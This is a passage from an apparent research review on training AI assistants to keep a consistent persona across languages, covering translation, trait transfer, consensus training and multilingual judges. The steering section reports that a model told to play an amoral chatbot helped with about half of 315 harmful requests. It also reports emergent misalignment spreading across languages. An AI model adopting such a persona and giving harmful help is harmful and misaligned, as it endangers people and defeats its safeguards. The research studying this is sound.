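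The teacher can write its answers in English and a translation model can turn them into German. The German training data then contains as much teasing as the English, on the same occasions. The first two sentences of the example translate easily. "I'm rooting for you both" would become *Ich drücke euch beiden die Daumen* (literally "I'm pressing my thumbs for you both"), which keeps the good wishes but loses the pun on roots. If enough jokes are lost this way, the student might learn a German humor made up mostly of friendly remarks. The translation model also has to choose between the informal *du* and the formal *Sie*, and a tease about dead plants can sound like a reproach with *Sie*.

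Better instructions to the translator can prevent some of this. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that detects harmful text according to a constitution. Its training data was written in English and translated into 46 languages. For each language, the developers told the translation model which script and level of formality to use and how to treat loanwords, and asked for text that read like a native speaker's message. HaloGuard has no assistant persona, but a developer could use the same kind of instructions to set one form of address for every in-character answer.

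The teacher model can generate answers in German from the English constitution. Given the English instruction "gently tease" and a request in German, it might write *Ich drücke dir die grünen Daumen*, which combines the German idiom for wishing luck with *grüner Daumen*, a green thumb. Translating the English answer would not have produced that joke. The student model learns humor that works in German, but this method doesn't control how much humor the teacher uses. If the teacher teases less in German than in English, the student will learn that difference too.

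Translated transcripts are better for an experiment on whether character training narrows the gap, because they hold the content constant. Generating the answers in German looks better for an assistant that people will use, provided the teacher writes German well. The developer could have raters score how strongly each answer teases, then select German answers whose average score matches that of the English ones. The reflections are easier, since the student can write them in German once somebody has translated ten prompts. Translating the English reflections instead would produce oddities such as a German biography built around an English acronym.

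### English personality training in Korean and Chinese models

None of this work would be necessary if a character trained in English appeared in other languages by itself. *Personality Vector* provides one of the few direct tests. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English dialogues written to show a high or low level of one personality trait, with 10,000 dialogues for each condition. They then subtracted the original model's weights from the trained model's weights. The difference, φ, represents what the training changed. Since Korean and Chinese versions of the same model already existed, the researchers could add φ to them without further training:

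new weights = base + 0.6 × (Korean model − base) + 1.4 × φ

They also randomly dropped part of each change and enlarged the rest, so that the two changes would interfere less. The new models then answered interview questions based on the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, with a Korean version for the Korean model. A GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores for extraversion.

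| Model | With low-extraversion training | Unchanged | With high-extraversion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, trained directly | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Korean, φ added | 3.00 | 3.15 | 4.44 |
| Chinese, φ added | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

High extraversion transferred well, with the score rising by 1.29 points in Korean and 1.50 in Chinese, compared with 1.68 in English. Low extraversion hardly transferred. The score fell by only 0.15 in Korean and 0.12 in Chinese, compared with 0.85 in English, even though the formula gave φ extra weight. The Korean model started above the middle of the scale, so its score could have fallen much further. *Personality Vector* correctly describes the transfer as successful in the intended direction, but for extraversion only the increases were large in Korean and Chinese.

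The Chinese model started 0.90 points less extraverted than the Korean one and was still 0.69 points less extraverted after both received the high-extraversion change. These are two separately trained models rather than one assistant speaking two languages, but they illustrate how a trait can transfer almost fully while most of the initial difference between models remains.

The questionnaire is also a weak measure of behavior. A model whose interview answers describe it as outgoing may not act that way when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet. The revealed-preference test would measure behavior better, but nobody applied it to these models.

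### A Socratic persona in seven languages

Malíčková (2026), in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, tried to turn compliant assistants into Socratic ones that answer excuses with short, pointed questions. The training data included 1,458 conversation pairs for instruction tuning and 440 preference pairs for DPO, with Slovak as the source language. Malíčková tested transfer with ten prompts in each of seven languages and counted an answer as Socratic if it ended with a question mark.

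| Language | Answers ending in a question | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6 of 10 | 4.1 |
| English | 3 of 10 | 4.8 |
| French | 2 of 10 | 5.3 |
| Italian | 1 of 10 | 5.1 |
| Slovak | 0 of 10 | 3.2 |
| German | 0 of 10 | 5.6 |
| Portuguese | 0 of 10 | 5.8 |

Ten prompts are too few to rank the languages. Spanish had 6 questions in 10 answers, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A difference as large as the one between Spanish and Slovak would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if those were the only two languages, but seven languages make 21 pairs, so a difference that large is more likely to arise by chance in at least one of them.

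A larger problem is that the Slovak answers contained no questions. Transfer means that a trait learned in one language appears in another, but here the trait did not appear even in Slovak, the source language. Malíčková attributes the failures to distant grammar and to how the model splits words into tokens. That explanation fits badly with the result for Portuguese, which scored zero although it is closely related to Spanish. The paper also describes the instruction data as multilingual in some places and as purely Slovak in others, so it is unclear which languages were new to the model.

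Brevity did spread, since the answers averaged under six words in every language. It may be the main thing the preference data taught. The preferred answers were short questions and the rejected ones were long and compliant, so DPO could reduce its loss by learning either the questioning or the shortness. In another of Malíčková's tests, answers shrank from about 95 words before DPO to about 3 afterwards. The share of answers ending in a question was 21.4% before DPO and between 12% and 32% afterwards, depending on the type of prompt. A developer who wants a trait to transfer would do well to make the preferred and rejected answers equally long, because otherwise length may transfer more readily than the trait.

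### Steering with an English persona

Other evidence comes from changing a model's activations while it answers. Kim and Kang (2026), whom Yoo and colleagues cite, found that directions for an "evil" persona transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages. If trained traits behave similarly, English is a good language to start from, and a character trained first in Swahili would spread less well.

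Yoo and colleagues ran a related test with the Assistant Axis. They instructed Qwen3-32B to play an amoral chatbot, then gave it 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Moving its activations strongly toward the assistant end of the axis lowered this to 22.9%, and moving them the other way raised it to 57.7%.

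They compared each language's own axis with the English one. Steering away from the assistant along the language's own axis produced 2.1 points more harmful help on average than steering along the English axis. That difference is modest, but so was the total rise of 6.6 points. Strong steering toward the assistant worked about equally well with either axis. An intervention built entirely from English data therefore made the model more likely to act as a safe assistant in other languages, even though the axes pointed in noticeably different directions. The test measures only one expressed value, the refusal to do harm, so it does not show whether warmth or humor would also transfer.

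The strength of an English intervention is harder to transfer to other languages. Activation capping, another technique for keeping a model in character, raises activations that fall below a threshold on the Assistant Axis up to that threshold. When Yoo and colleagues used the threshold and axis calibrated in English, the default English state lay above the threshold and the default states of all 30 other languages lay below it. The technique would therefore alter typical answers in every language except English, most of all in those with the least web text. A developer could calibrate the threshold for each language, but would first have to decide on the right level.

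Results on refusal are also mixed. Yoo and colleagues cite one study in which refusal directions taken from English increased refusals of harmful requests across languages, and another in which the English refusal signal was only weakly present in four African languages.

A researcher who steers a model applies the same push in every language, whereas a trained persona has to emerge by itself from the weights. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data gives a model a broadly bad character, is closer to character training than steering is. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* trained the Tiny Aya models on harmful English text, tested them in eight languages, and concluded that circuits shared between languages can spread such failures from one language to another. This makes it more plausible that a wanted character learned in English can also reach other languages.

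### User personas in 85 languages

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) presents a persona dataset of about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages. The personas describe users, not the assistant. Each of the 743,010 profiles gives a background and a writing style, including habits such as typos, emoji and switching between languages. A model rewrote the user's messages in existing conversations to match a profile, keeping the request the same, and then wrote new assistant replies.

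The model that wrote the replies in PersonaFactory could see the user's profile, but the stored conversations leave it out. A student trained on them learns to infer the user's style from the messages and adjust to it, and Doan and colleagues report that models trained on this data match their users' style more closely. Maiya and colleagues left out the constitution in the same way in *Open Character Training*, but their student learns a character that stays the same for every user.

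Such training could make an assistant's persona differ more between languages. If the Hindi profiles produce chattier messages than the German ones, the assistant will practice being chattier in Hindi. To measure the persona gap fairly, researchers would then need to give the assistant equally chatty messages in both languages. Otherwise they would count adaptation to the user as part of the gap.

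The collection could still supply requests for character training. Requests translated from English tend to sound as if one careful person wrote them all, while real users write in many ways. Doan and colleagues also found that translating a message literally and then restyling it preserved the request and produced the right language more reliably than doing both at once, though slightly less of the intended style came through. The same two steps might work for the houseplant answer. A literal translation would keep the amount of teasing, and the restyling could replace the lost pun.

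### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude can adapt its tone and style to the setting, but its underlying values and personality should stay constant, like those of a good actor who plays different parts. By that standard, Claude may be more formal in Japanese than in English, but it should be as honest about a business plan in Hindi as in Russian.

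Anthropic's researchers nevertheless found that the values Claude expressed a few months later differed between languages. The company did not specify the languages of its data in its 2024 account of character training, so outsiders cannot tell whether the differences remain because the training was mostly in English or despite training in many languages. Adding languages is the obvious step if the training was mostly in English, but more of the same data might achieve little if it already covered many languages.

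### The missing before-and-after test

No known study measures a persona gap before and after character training in several languages. In November 2026, Yoo and colleagues still left it to future work to examine whether training can make the assistant persona more consistent and whether that would improve behavior. The case for multilingual character training therefore rests on two separate findings, that character training works in English and that some traits partly transfer.

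The published tools would be enough for a first experiment. Researchers could take one model and one constitution and train four versions: one on English transcripts, one on translated transcripts, one on answers generated in each language, and one on multilingual data with no particular character. Before and after training, they would run the revealed-preference test in every language, including some that no version was trained on.

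With 25,000 judgments and 150 traits, each trait appears in about 333 comparisons. If the model chooses a trait about half the time, the standard error of its score is roughly 19 Elo points. This is enough to clearly detect a 200-point difference in warmth between Hindi and Russian, but confirming a 30-point difference would need more data.

The researchers would also need to choose a language for the trait words. If the system prompt uses the English word "supportive" in every language, the meaning stays the same, but the English may draw the model toward its English persona and hide part of the gap. If they translate the word, the model's behavior in Hindi may differ only because the Hindi word means something slightly different. Running the test both ways on the untrained model would show how much this choice matters before they pay for training.

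## Whether the persona should be the same in every language

A developer who has measured a persona gap and has data that can close it must still decide which behavior to train for. Claude's answers in Hindi could become as rigorous as those in Russian, the Russian answers could become as warm as the Hindi ones, or both could move to some point in between. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it isn't yet sure how much of the variation in Claude's values is desirable. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, or it may come closer to the behavior Anthropic intended in some languages than in others. Claude's constitution describes values such as warmth, caution and honesty but does not specify how they should vary between languages.

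### Three possible targets

Two example requests help to compare the options. In one, a user asks for feedback on a plan for a café with 12 seats. The plan assumes 400 customers a day, and the café would lose money with fewer than 300. In the other, a 30-year-old woman has a job offer in a distant city, but her parents, who are in good health, want her to stay and live with them. Each user might write in Hindi or Russian.

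| Target | Feedback on the café | Advice about the job |
|---|---|---|
| One persona everywhere | The same verdict, equally blunt in both languages | The same advice in the same tone |
| Shared values, local manners | The same verdict, with as much politeness as speakers expect | The same weight for her wishes and her parents', in a tone that suits the language |
| A character for each language community | Speakers decide how frank the assistant should be | Speakers decide how much the parents' wishes should count |

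### One persona everywhere

The first argument for a single persona is fairness. The café's finances are the same in every language, and a founder who gets a gentler verdict in Hindi may lose her savings. Many people also use two languages and would have reason to distrust an assistant that changed its advice between them. Language also reveals little about what a person values. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, point out that a question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

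But a single persona will reflect some cultures' values more than others'. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, 55 questions from the World Values Survey, chosen mainly because countries disagree about them. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86) and the Netherlands (0.85), and least with Libya's (0.28). The United States ranked fourteenth. If this persona became the standard, the woman with the job offer would get roughly northern European advice in every language.

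Pourdavood also reports that Claude's answers to most of the questions fell outside the range of national averages in the survey. A national average rarely comes near either end of the scale because it mixes people who answer 1 with people who answer 10, but one person with firm opinions often does. Many individual Germans would also fall outside that range, so the correlations are better evidence that the persona reflects a particular culture.

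In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic states its goal that Claude behave in safe and beneficial ways "across all circumstances". The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a further hope that people "across ethical traditions" would find Claude sensible and "culturally savvy". Anthropic does not aim for values that everyone shares, and a Libyan user could find an adviser sensible without agreeing with it about religion. Low correlations with national averages therefore do not show that Anthropic has failed by this standard, but they do make it important to ask Libyan users whether they find Claude sensible.

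### Shared values, local manners

OpenAI has adopted a version of the second target. According to its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts it presents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, bars localization from overriding any principle above the level of a "guideline", except to comply with the law. Anthropic's comparison of Claude to an actor who plays different parts suggests a similar target.

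Claude already does something like this when a user writes in English and names a country. Pourdavood turned the survey questions into requests for advice, such as one from a father whose traditional relatives want him to tell his gay son that being gay is wrong. In each request, the user began by saying they were writing from one of 12 countries. Claude adjusted its framing to the country, but the values implied by its advice hardly changed. The language of a conversation may therefore affect Claude more than the country a user names. But the comparison with Anthropic's results is loose, because the models and measures differ and a shift that shows up in 300,000 conversations can easily be missed in 55 answers per country.

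The difficulty with this target is deciding what counts as manner. One answer about the café could open with the missing customers, while another could praise the menu and the location for three paragraphs before giving the same figures. Both contain every relevant fact, but their readers may judge the café's chances differently.

Readers also adjust for the politeness they expect. A British manager who calls a plan "quite good" may intend less praise than an American who uses the same words. If Hindi speakers expect praise at the start and discount it, they learn the same thing from the gentle answer as Russian speakers learn from the blunt one. A literal Hindi translation of the blunt answer would then sound harsher than its author intended. Training that equalizes warmth scores across languages could therefore create a difference in what users understand.

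It makes more sense to compare what readers conclude. Researchers could give the Hindi answer to Hindi speakers and the Russian answer to Russian speakers, and ask both groups how likely the café is to survive its first year. The answers differ only in manner if the estimates match, but if the Hindi speakers are more hopeful, the politeness has changed the substance. Anthropic's business-plan example amounts to a guess that the estimates would not match.

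The job offer is harder because much of the answer falls between manner and substance. An honorific or an opening sentence about how much her parents love her is manner, while telling her to take the job or suggesting that an uncle mediate is substance. Whether the answer describes the parents' request as pressure or as concern, and how many sentences it gives to each side, are somewhere in between. Readers could report what they think the answer encourages her to do. If their reports agreed across languages, that would show that the advice is consistent, but somebody would still have to choose the shared values behind it.

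### A character for each language community

If values have to be chosen, the people affected by an assistant's answers have a strong claim to choose them. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue for this for national models, which a country develops for its own public, and use Denmark as their example. They warn that a national model without its own constitution may simply adopt the norms of the large AI companies. They want citizens to help revise the constitution continually. They also propose that its sections be replaceable one at a time, that each statement have a traceable justification, and that the document make clear who wrote it and for whom.

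Their most useful idea concerns disagreement. Every provision would have one of three labels, which a Danish assembly might apply to the job offer as follows:

- Settled: nearly everyone agrees that the assistant must not tell an adult that she has to obey her parents.
- Contested: religious and secular members still disagree, after informed discussion, about how much the parents' wishes should count. The constitution then contains a main text and a minority text of equal standing.
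- Underdetermined: the assembly deliberately leaves a matter open, such as which country's law applies when the user lives abroad.

A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement is about values rather than facts and a recognizable group holds the dissenting view. The model could then present both views, use the main text unless a particular service calls for the other, or refer the matter to a person. Ordinary preference training would instead nearly erase the minority's view.

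Beltoft and colleagues have only simulated the process and have not trained a model on the result. Their simulation had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, with half the seats for developers and half for citizens drawn by lot. A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95% of runs passed when at most 55% of citizens were trying to get harmful provisions adopted.

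The assumptions produce much of this result. All the developers are honest. Honest members vote for a harmful proposal 15% of the time by mistake, and malicious members vote for it 95% of the time. If b is the malicious share of the citizens, a harmful proposal receives on average

0.15 × (50 − 25b) + 0.95 × 25b = 7.5 + 20b

votes and needs 25. The average reaches 25 only when b is about 0.88, though an unlucky draw can produce a bad committee well before that. Without the developers' seats, the average would be 7.5 + 40b, which reaches 25 when b is about 0.44. The safety of the process therefore depends on giving half the votes to people the citizens did not choose. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that reserving even more seats for developers would make the process safer but leave citizens with less power.

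Few languages match a single country as closely as Danish does, which is a bigger problem for assistants. A constitution for Spanish would need agreement among some twenty countries. A community may also outvote the people who most need an outside view, such as the gay son in Pourdavood's example, or it may choose a flattering assistant and leave café owners to bear the losses. Beltoft and colleagues guard against the worst outcomes by treating provisions based on human rights as settled from the start. With that protection, the third target becomes a version of the second in which the community decides more.

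An assistant with a different character in each language would still speak to everyone who uses that language in a single voice. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers from each of 23 open models to 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages. They measured how similar the answers were using text embeddings, which represent each answer as a list of numbers. A score of 1 means two answers are as alike as possible on this measure.

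| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From one model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from one model were more alike than answers from different people in all 13 languages, and answers from different models were more alike than people's in every language but Basque. Models also gave less varied answers in the languages they translated into best, so better training data in a language may come with more uniform answers. The study measured similarity in content and wording, not in values as such. Because volunteers wrote different prompts in each language, it cannot show whether a model gives the same answer in Hindi as in English. Models can give very uniform answers within each language, as the study found, and still have a large persona gap between languages.

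### Training directly for agreement

Most of the methods described so far would affect consistency only indirectly. Consensus-driven preference optimization, which Resck and colleagues proposed in May 2026, trains for it directly. They took their multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, a test of local knowledge, and removed country names, so that "What is the most popular sport in Mexico?" became "What is the most popular sport?"

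1. The model answers each question in eight languages.
2. The consensus is the option that the most languages choose. At least two languages must choose it, and a tie for first place means there is no consensus.
3. Each language gets one preference pair, with the consensus as the preferred answer. The rejected answer is what the model said in that language if it disagreed, and otherwise a random other option.
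4. The researchers discard some questions so that languages that often disagree do not dominate the corrections.
5. DPO trains the model on all eight versions of a question together.

Suppose the model answers "football" in Spanish, Arabic and Greek, "baseball" in English and Korean, "badminton" in Chinese and Indonesian, and "wrestling" in Persian. Football wins with three of the eight votes, and training then pushes the model toward that answer in the other five languages.

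The researchers measure consistency with the version of Fleiss's kappa described earlier. It treats each invalid answer as its own category, so that answer never matches any other. Dropping invalid answers would overstate the consistency of a model that often gives them in Persian. In the sports example, 5 of the 28 pairs of languages agree, or 18%. With four options, chance agreement is about 25%, so kappa for this question alone would be about −0.1.

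| Before and after training | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, multiple choice (kappa) | 0.309 → 0.405 | 0.409 → 0.484 | 0.581 → 0.658 |
| Agreement, short free answers (kappa) | 0.069 → 0.079 | 0.111 → 0.140 | 0.237 → 0.283 |
| Answers that fit a stated nationality (%) | 42.4 → 43.2 | 49.9 → 43.1 | 58.4 → 55.9 |
| Local knowledge, the eight countries in training (%) | 62.7 → 62.4 | 69.8 → 62.0 | 72.7 → 71.1 |

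Multiple-choice agreement rose in all three models. Agreement also rose when the models wrote a short phrase instead of choosing from options, but only Gemma's increase on that task was clearly larger than chance. These scores don't show whether the same training would make an assistant equally frank in eight languages.

The third row tests whether the model's answers still fit the user persona. Llama got worse, with about seven fewer fitting answers per hundred. A softer form of consensus, which gives more weight to languages in which the model is confident and skips close votes, brought Llama's score back up to 48.2% without a significant change in consistency. Resck and colleagues suspect that Llama's score fell most because its answers had depended most on the language of the prompt. The test is also less direct than its name suggests, because the prompt told the model "You are a person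 from" a given country, which is closer to assigning the model a role than to describing the user.

Resck and colleagues recommend this training only where a user persona makes clear which culture the answer should fit. Without one, they think it is often appropriate for the answer to adapt to the language. But the training questions were neutral, and the agreement scores in the table come from prompts without a persona. The method therefore also removes variation that Resck and colleagues would often want to keep.

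### Whose answer becomes the consensus

When a question has a right answer, it makes sense to take a vote among the model's answers in different languages. If a model were right 60% of the time in each of seven languages, and its errors were independent, the majority would be right 71% of the time. Errors within one model are not independent, so the real benefit is smaller. For questions of value, a vote only identifies the most common answer, which would be praise if the model praised the café in five of eight languages and warned about the customers in the other three.

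English has some advantage in such a vote. In Qwen's final training set, the Greek answer was invalid or differed from the consensus on 48% of questions, compared with 27% for English, so Greek received almost twice as many corrections. The difference was much smaller in the larger models. In Gemma, for example, it was 18% for Greek and 14% for English. The consensus answers also leaned toward the United States, whose share was up to 4.1 percentage points higher than among the untrained model's own answers. Little of this shift carried over to the trained models, in which no country's share changed by more than 1.2 points. But American answers made up 10 to 14% of the total before training, compared with about 6% under an equal division, and training left that imbalance roughly unchanged.

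The result also depends on which languages are included in the vote. A set with five European languages may produce a different consensus from one with five Asian languages. The consensus will not always match the English advice, either. Won and Hu's models were more confrontational in English than in the other languages on average, so a vote might make the English advice milder.

Some methods treat the English answer as correct instead of taking a vote. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with an earlier consensus method and with direct consistency training, which teaches a model to rank the options in the same order in every language without choosing a correct one. The researchers trained three models on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, using all the available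 languages together.

| Method | Change in agreement between languages (points) |
|---|---|
| English answer as the reference | −1.4 to +21.0 |
| Consensus of languages | +0.1 to +2.4 |
| Direct consistency training | +7.5 to +20.4 |

Direct consistency training was the most reliable method, so a developer who wants the same answers in every language does not have to use the English answer or the majority answer as the target. The gains carried over poorly to other tests unless the answers had the same format. Consistency training on multiple-choice questions may therefore do little to make several paragraphs of advice about a job offer consistent between languages.

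Making a model's answers more alike across languages can also remove differences that users need. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, give the example of the emergency telephone number, which should not become 911 in every language. They applied four alignment methods to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested it in six languages. All four methods improved general knowledge on average, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but reduced accuracy on BLEnD questions about local knowledge when the questions did not name the country. The method with the largest loss gained 1.9 points on general knowledge and lost 3.4 on these local questions. Ordinary instruction tuning on translated English data reduced accuracy on them the least.

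Qi and colleagues found no systematic loss of this kind on multiple-choice questions, and only small drops when models answered freely in languages other than English. Their multiple-choice test had just 125 questions in five languages, so it could have missed losses as small as those Han and colleagues report. The studies also used different methods and models. These studies measure knowledge, and a developer who wants a consistent persona can avoid much of the problem by leaving local facts out of the training data. This will not always be easy, because some answers combine local facts with values. Qi and colleagues note that a question about whether to tip after a meal would usually get a yes in English and a no in Japanese. The answer is partly a fact about restaurants and partly a view about manners.

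### What professionals think about medical answers

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether an AI system's medical answers should depend on the language of the question. The respondents were 170 medical professionals, 121 specialists in language technology and 57 anthropologists. They had to choose whether the answer should rest on current science regardless of language, or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language.

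| Group | Chose the same answer in every language (%) |
|---|---|
| Language technology specialists | 61.2 |
| Medical professionals | 53.7 |
| Anthropologists | 19.2 |

Only the anthropologists had a clear preference in all three countries. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany preferred identical answers, compared with 43% in the United States. Experts don't seem to agree even on this question, but the survey included no patients and no one from a country where traditional medicine plays a large role.

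The two statements also combine questions that the café example separates. As Bui and colleagues acknowledge, respondents who chose adaptation may have wanted different treatments, or only a different way of explaining the same treatment. A wish for different treatments would support a character for each community, while a wish for different explanations would fit shared values with local manners.

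Some medical content varies by country rather than by language. American osteoporosis guidelines use a risk calculator with about ten variables, while those in German-speaking countries use one with more than fifty. A German speaker living in Chicago probably needs the American guideline in German. The assistant can handle such cases by asking where the user lives, without changing its persona.

### Asking the speakers

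Anthropic writes that deciding how Claude's values should vary would mean "understanding and weighing the perspectives" of the people who speak each language. Bui and colleagues found that having models play those people does not work as a substitute. They gave the same two statements to 11 open models and told them to answer as members of each profession. In the role of a medical professional, the models chose identical answers 83.6% of the time, 30 percentage points more often than real medical professionals did. The models' answers also did not reproduce the difference between Germany and the United States.

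A real consultation has to begin by choosing whom to ask. Surveying only people who already use Claude in Hindi would give an unrepresentative sample of Hindi speakers and miss those who gave up on it because of its manner. The Community Alignment project has shown that researchers can recruit balanced samples in several countries. Estimating the share of people who hold an opinion to within 5 percentage points requires about 385 people per group, so surveying Spanish speakers in Mexico, Spain and Argentina separately would require more than 1,100.

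The questions put to speakers matter as much. Most people cannot say in the abstract how much rigor they want, but they can compare answers. For the café example, the researchers could write four answers, combining a frank or softened verdict with plain or very polite language. They could vary the advice and tone in the same way for the job offer. Speakers' choices would show whether they want different manners, different substance or both, which the medical survey could not show.

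People may also prefer an answer that is bad for them. The founder may enjoy the praise and wish a year later that someone had warned her. Anthropic suggests using Anthropic Interviewer, its tool for interviewing users, to ask about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, and then checking how their replies correlate with the values Claude expressed. These correlations could mislead, because people in distress probably get warmer answers and also report lower wellbeing, which would make warmth look harmful. Randomly assigning users to a warmer or more rigorous version would avoid this problem.

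No survey can determine how to weigh its replies. If 55% of Hindi speakers want the assistant to put the parents' wishes first and 45% do not, a developer can follow the majority, present both views or let each user choose. The developer can also decide separately for each trait whether the persona should be the same in every language. Speakers of Hindi and Russian might want equally frank feedback on the café but different advice about the job. In that case, training should make the assistant equally frank in both languages but let its advice about the job differ.

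## Judging quality and counting the cost in many languages

If a developer wants the assistant to be equally frank in Hindi and Russian, a judge has to recognize frankness in both. In preference training and character training, that judge is usually a reward model or another language model. If it misjudges tone in one language, training will reward the wrong tone there. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint exercise by several governments' AI safety institutes, that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoid a direct "no", which speakers would find impolite. A judge that favors plain refusals might score the Japanese answer as evasive, and training would then make the assistant ruder in Japanese.

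Few researchers study such judges outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers on AI judges in the main archive of language-technology research. Only 33 of them used a judge in multilingual or low-resource work, and in those papers the researchers often relied on a single judge and trusted it too much.

### M-RewardBench and mR3

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of reward models outside English. Its starting point was RewardBench, an English set of requests that each come with a better and a worse answer. The researchers translated it into 23 other languages with Google Translate, and human reviewers removed items with bad translations or ideas specific to English, which left about 2,870 items per language. A judge gets an item right if it picks the answer labelled as better in the English set,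 so guessing scores 50%.

The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 83.5%. Language models instructed to act as judges scored on average about 3 points lower than in English. Models trained as reward models, or trained with DPO and used as judges, lost more than 8 points on average and up to 13. The losses varied by category. Tülu 2 13B, for example, lost 20 points on ordinary chat but gained one on reasoning. Most of the cases in which a judge reversed its verdict between languages were also in chat, the category where an assistant's manner matters most.

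Scores have risen since. *mR3*, from October 2025, describes judges trained on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. They score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, so a developer could in principle give them a description of a trait to score against. The largest reached 89.2%, but the same Qwen model already scored 88.5% without this training, so most of the progress since 2024 came from better base models. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured 90.8% for Qwen3.6-35B, the first judge in their CROCO experiment.

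A judge's higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better assistant. In the mR3 paper, DPO on preference pairs chosen by mR3 raised a Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4.1 mini from 39.1% to 45.2% across 23 languages. Using an Nvidia judge instead raised it to 47.0%, even though that judge scored slightly lower than mR3 on M-RewardBench and ten points lower on another multilingual test.

M-RewardBench is also a poor guide to persona, because it treats the English preference label as correct in every language. Gureja and colleagues found cases where people preferred, in another language, the answer that the English label rejected, and they left cultural preferences to later work. If Hindi speakers preferred a gentler answer that the English label rejected, a judge would lose points for choosing it.

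### The same answer scores higher in Hindi

Picking the better of two answers is easier than giving answers in different languages comparable scores. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score the same answers from M-RewardBench in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic scored highest, while English, French, Italian and Spanish scored near the bottom. Among the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81, so answers in languages with less web text tended to score higher.

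Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, whereas Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate and filtered the results. Translation errors could explain some of the differences but are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because they are more common in languages with less text and would normally lower scores there. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, though this did not explain the whole effect.

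Accuracy on pairs of answers doesn't show how differently a reward model can score two languages. One model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when the researchers accepted every answer above a fixed score, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

A judge that scores some languages more generously than others can mislead an attempt to close a persona gap. Suppose the target is a score of 4 out of 5 for candor in every language, and the judge scores Hindi answers a quarter point too high and French answers a quarter point too low. Training will then settle at a true level of 3.75 in Hindi and 4.25 in French, creating a half-point gap even though the scores match. DPO on pairs within one language avoids this error but cannot target the gap itself. A developer could estimate the judge's shift between two languages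 by having it score answers that bilingual speakers have rated equally candid in both, then subtract that shift from its scores.

The finding is also relevant to Anthropic's study, in which a Claude model labeled responses as warm most in Hindi and Arabic and as rigorous most in English and Russian. Marking a value as present is a different task from scoring quality, so the overlap may be a coincidence, but it is still a good reason to have Hindi speakers label a sample of those conversations.

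### Grammar is easier to judge than tone

AI judges agree with native speakers more on grammar than on subtler matters. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found a correlation of 0.46 between AI and native-speaker scores for grammar in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The correlation for the overall correctness of the Bashkir was 0.16, which could be due to chance.

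AI judges have difficulty with social impressions even in a language with plenty of text. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) compared how Japanese raters and six AI judges scored matched emails by native and non-native writers. The Japanese raters scored the non-native emails lower on fluency, status and solidarity (roughly, how close and likable the writer seems). All six AI judges understated the difference in solidarity. A judge with this weakness might also miss part of the difference between a warm answer and a merely correct one.

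Judges can favor translated wording too. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between human-written text and a version that had been machine-translated into another language and back. They tested 200 items in each of 30 languages, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4o's preference for the machine version was small in languages with a lot of text and much larger in languages with little. A judge they trained to ignore signs of translation chose the machine version in 8% of its consistent verdicts, compared with 25% after ordinary training, and scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench. The disfluent judge in the Norwegian experiment did little harm, but it compared only the model's own answers. A judge that chooses between translated and native answers could do more harm.

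### MENLO and the distance from human judges

Meta's *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a large human benchmark for manner. It contains 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, including Hindi in the Latin alphabet and several kinds of English. Native speakers translated English request templates and filled in local details, such as the name of a holiday. Leading models wrote the answers, and at least three native speakers rated each pair from 1 to 5 on one of four dimensions.

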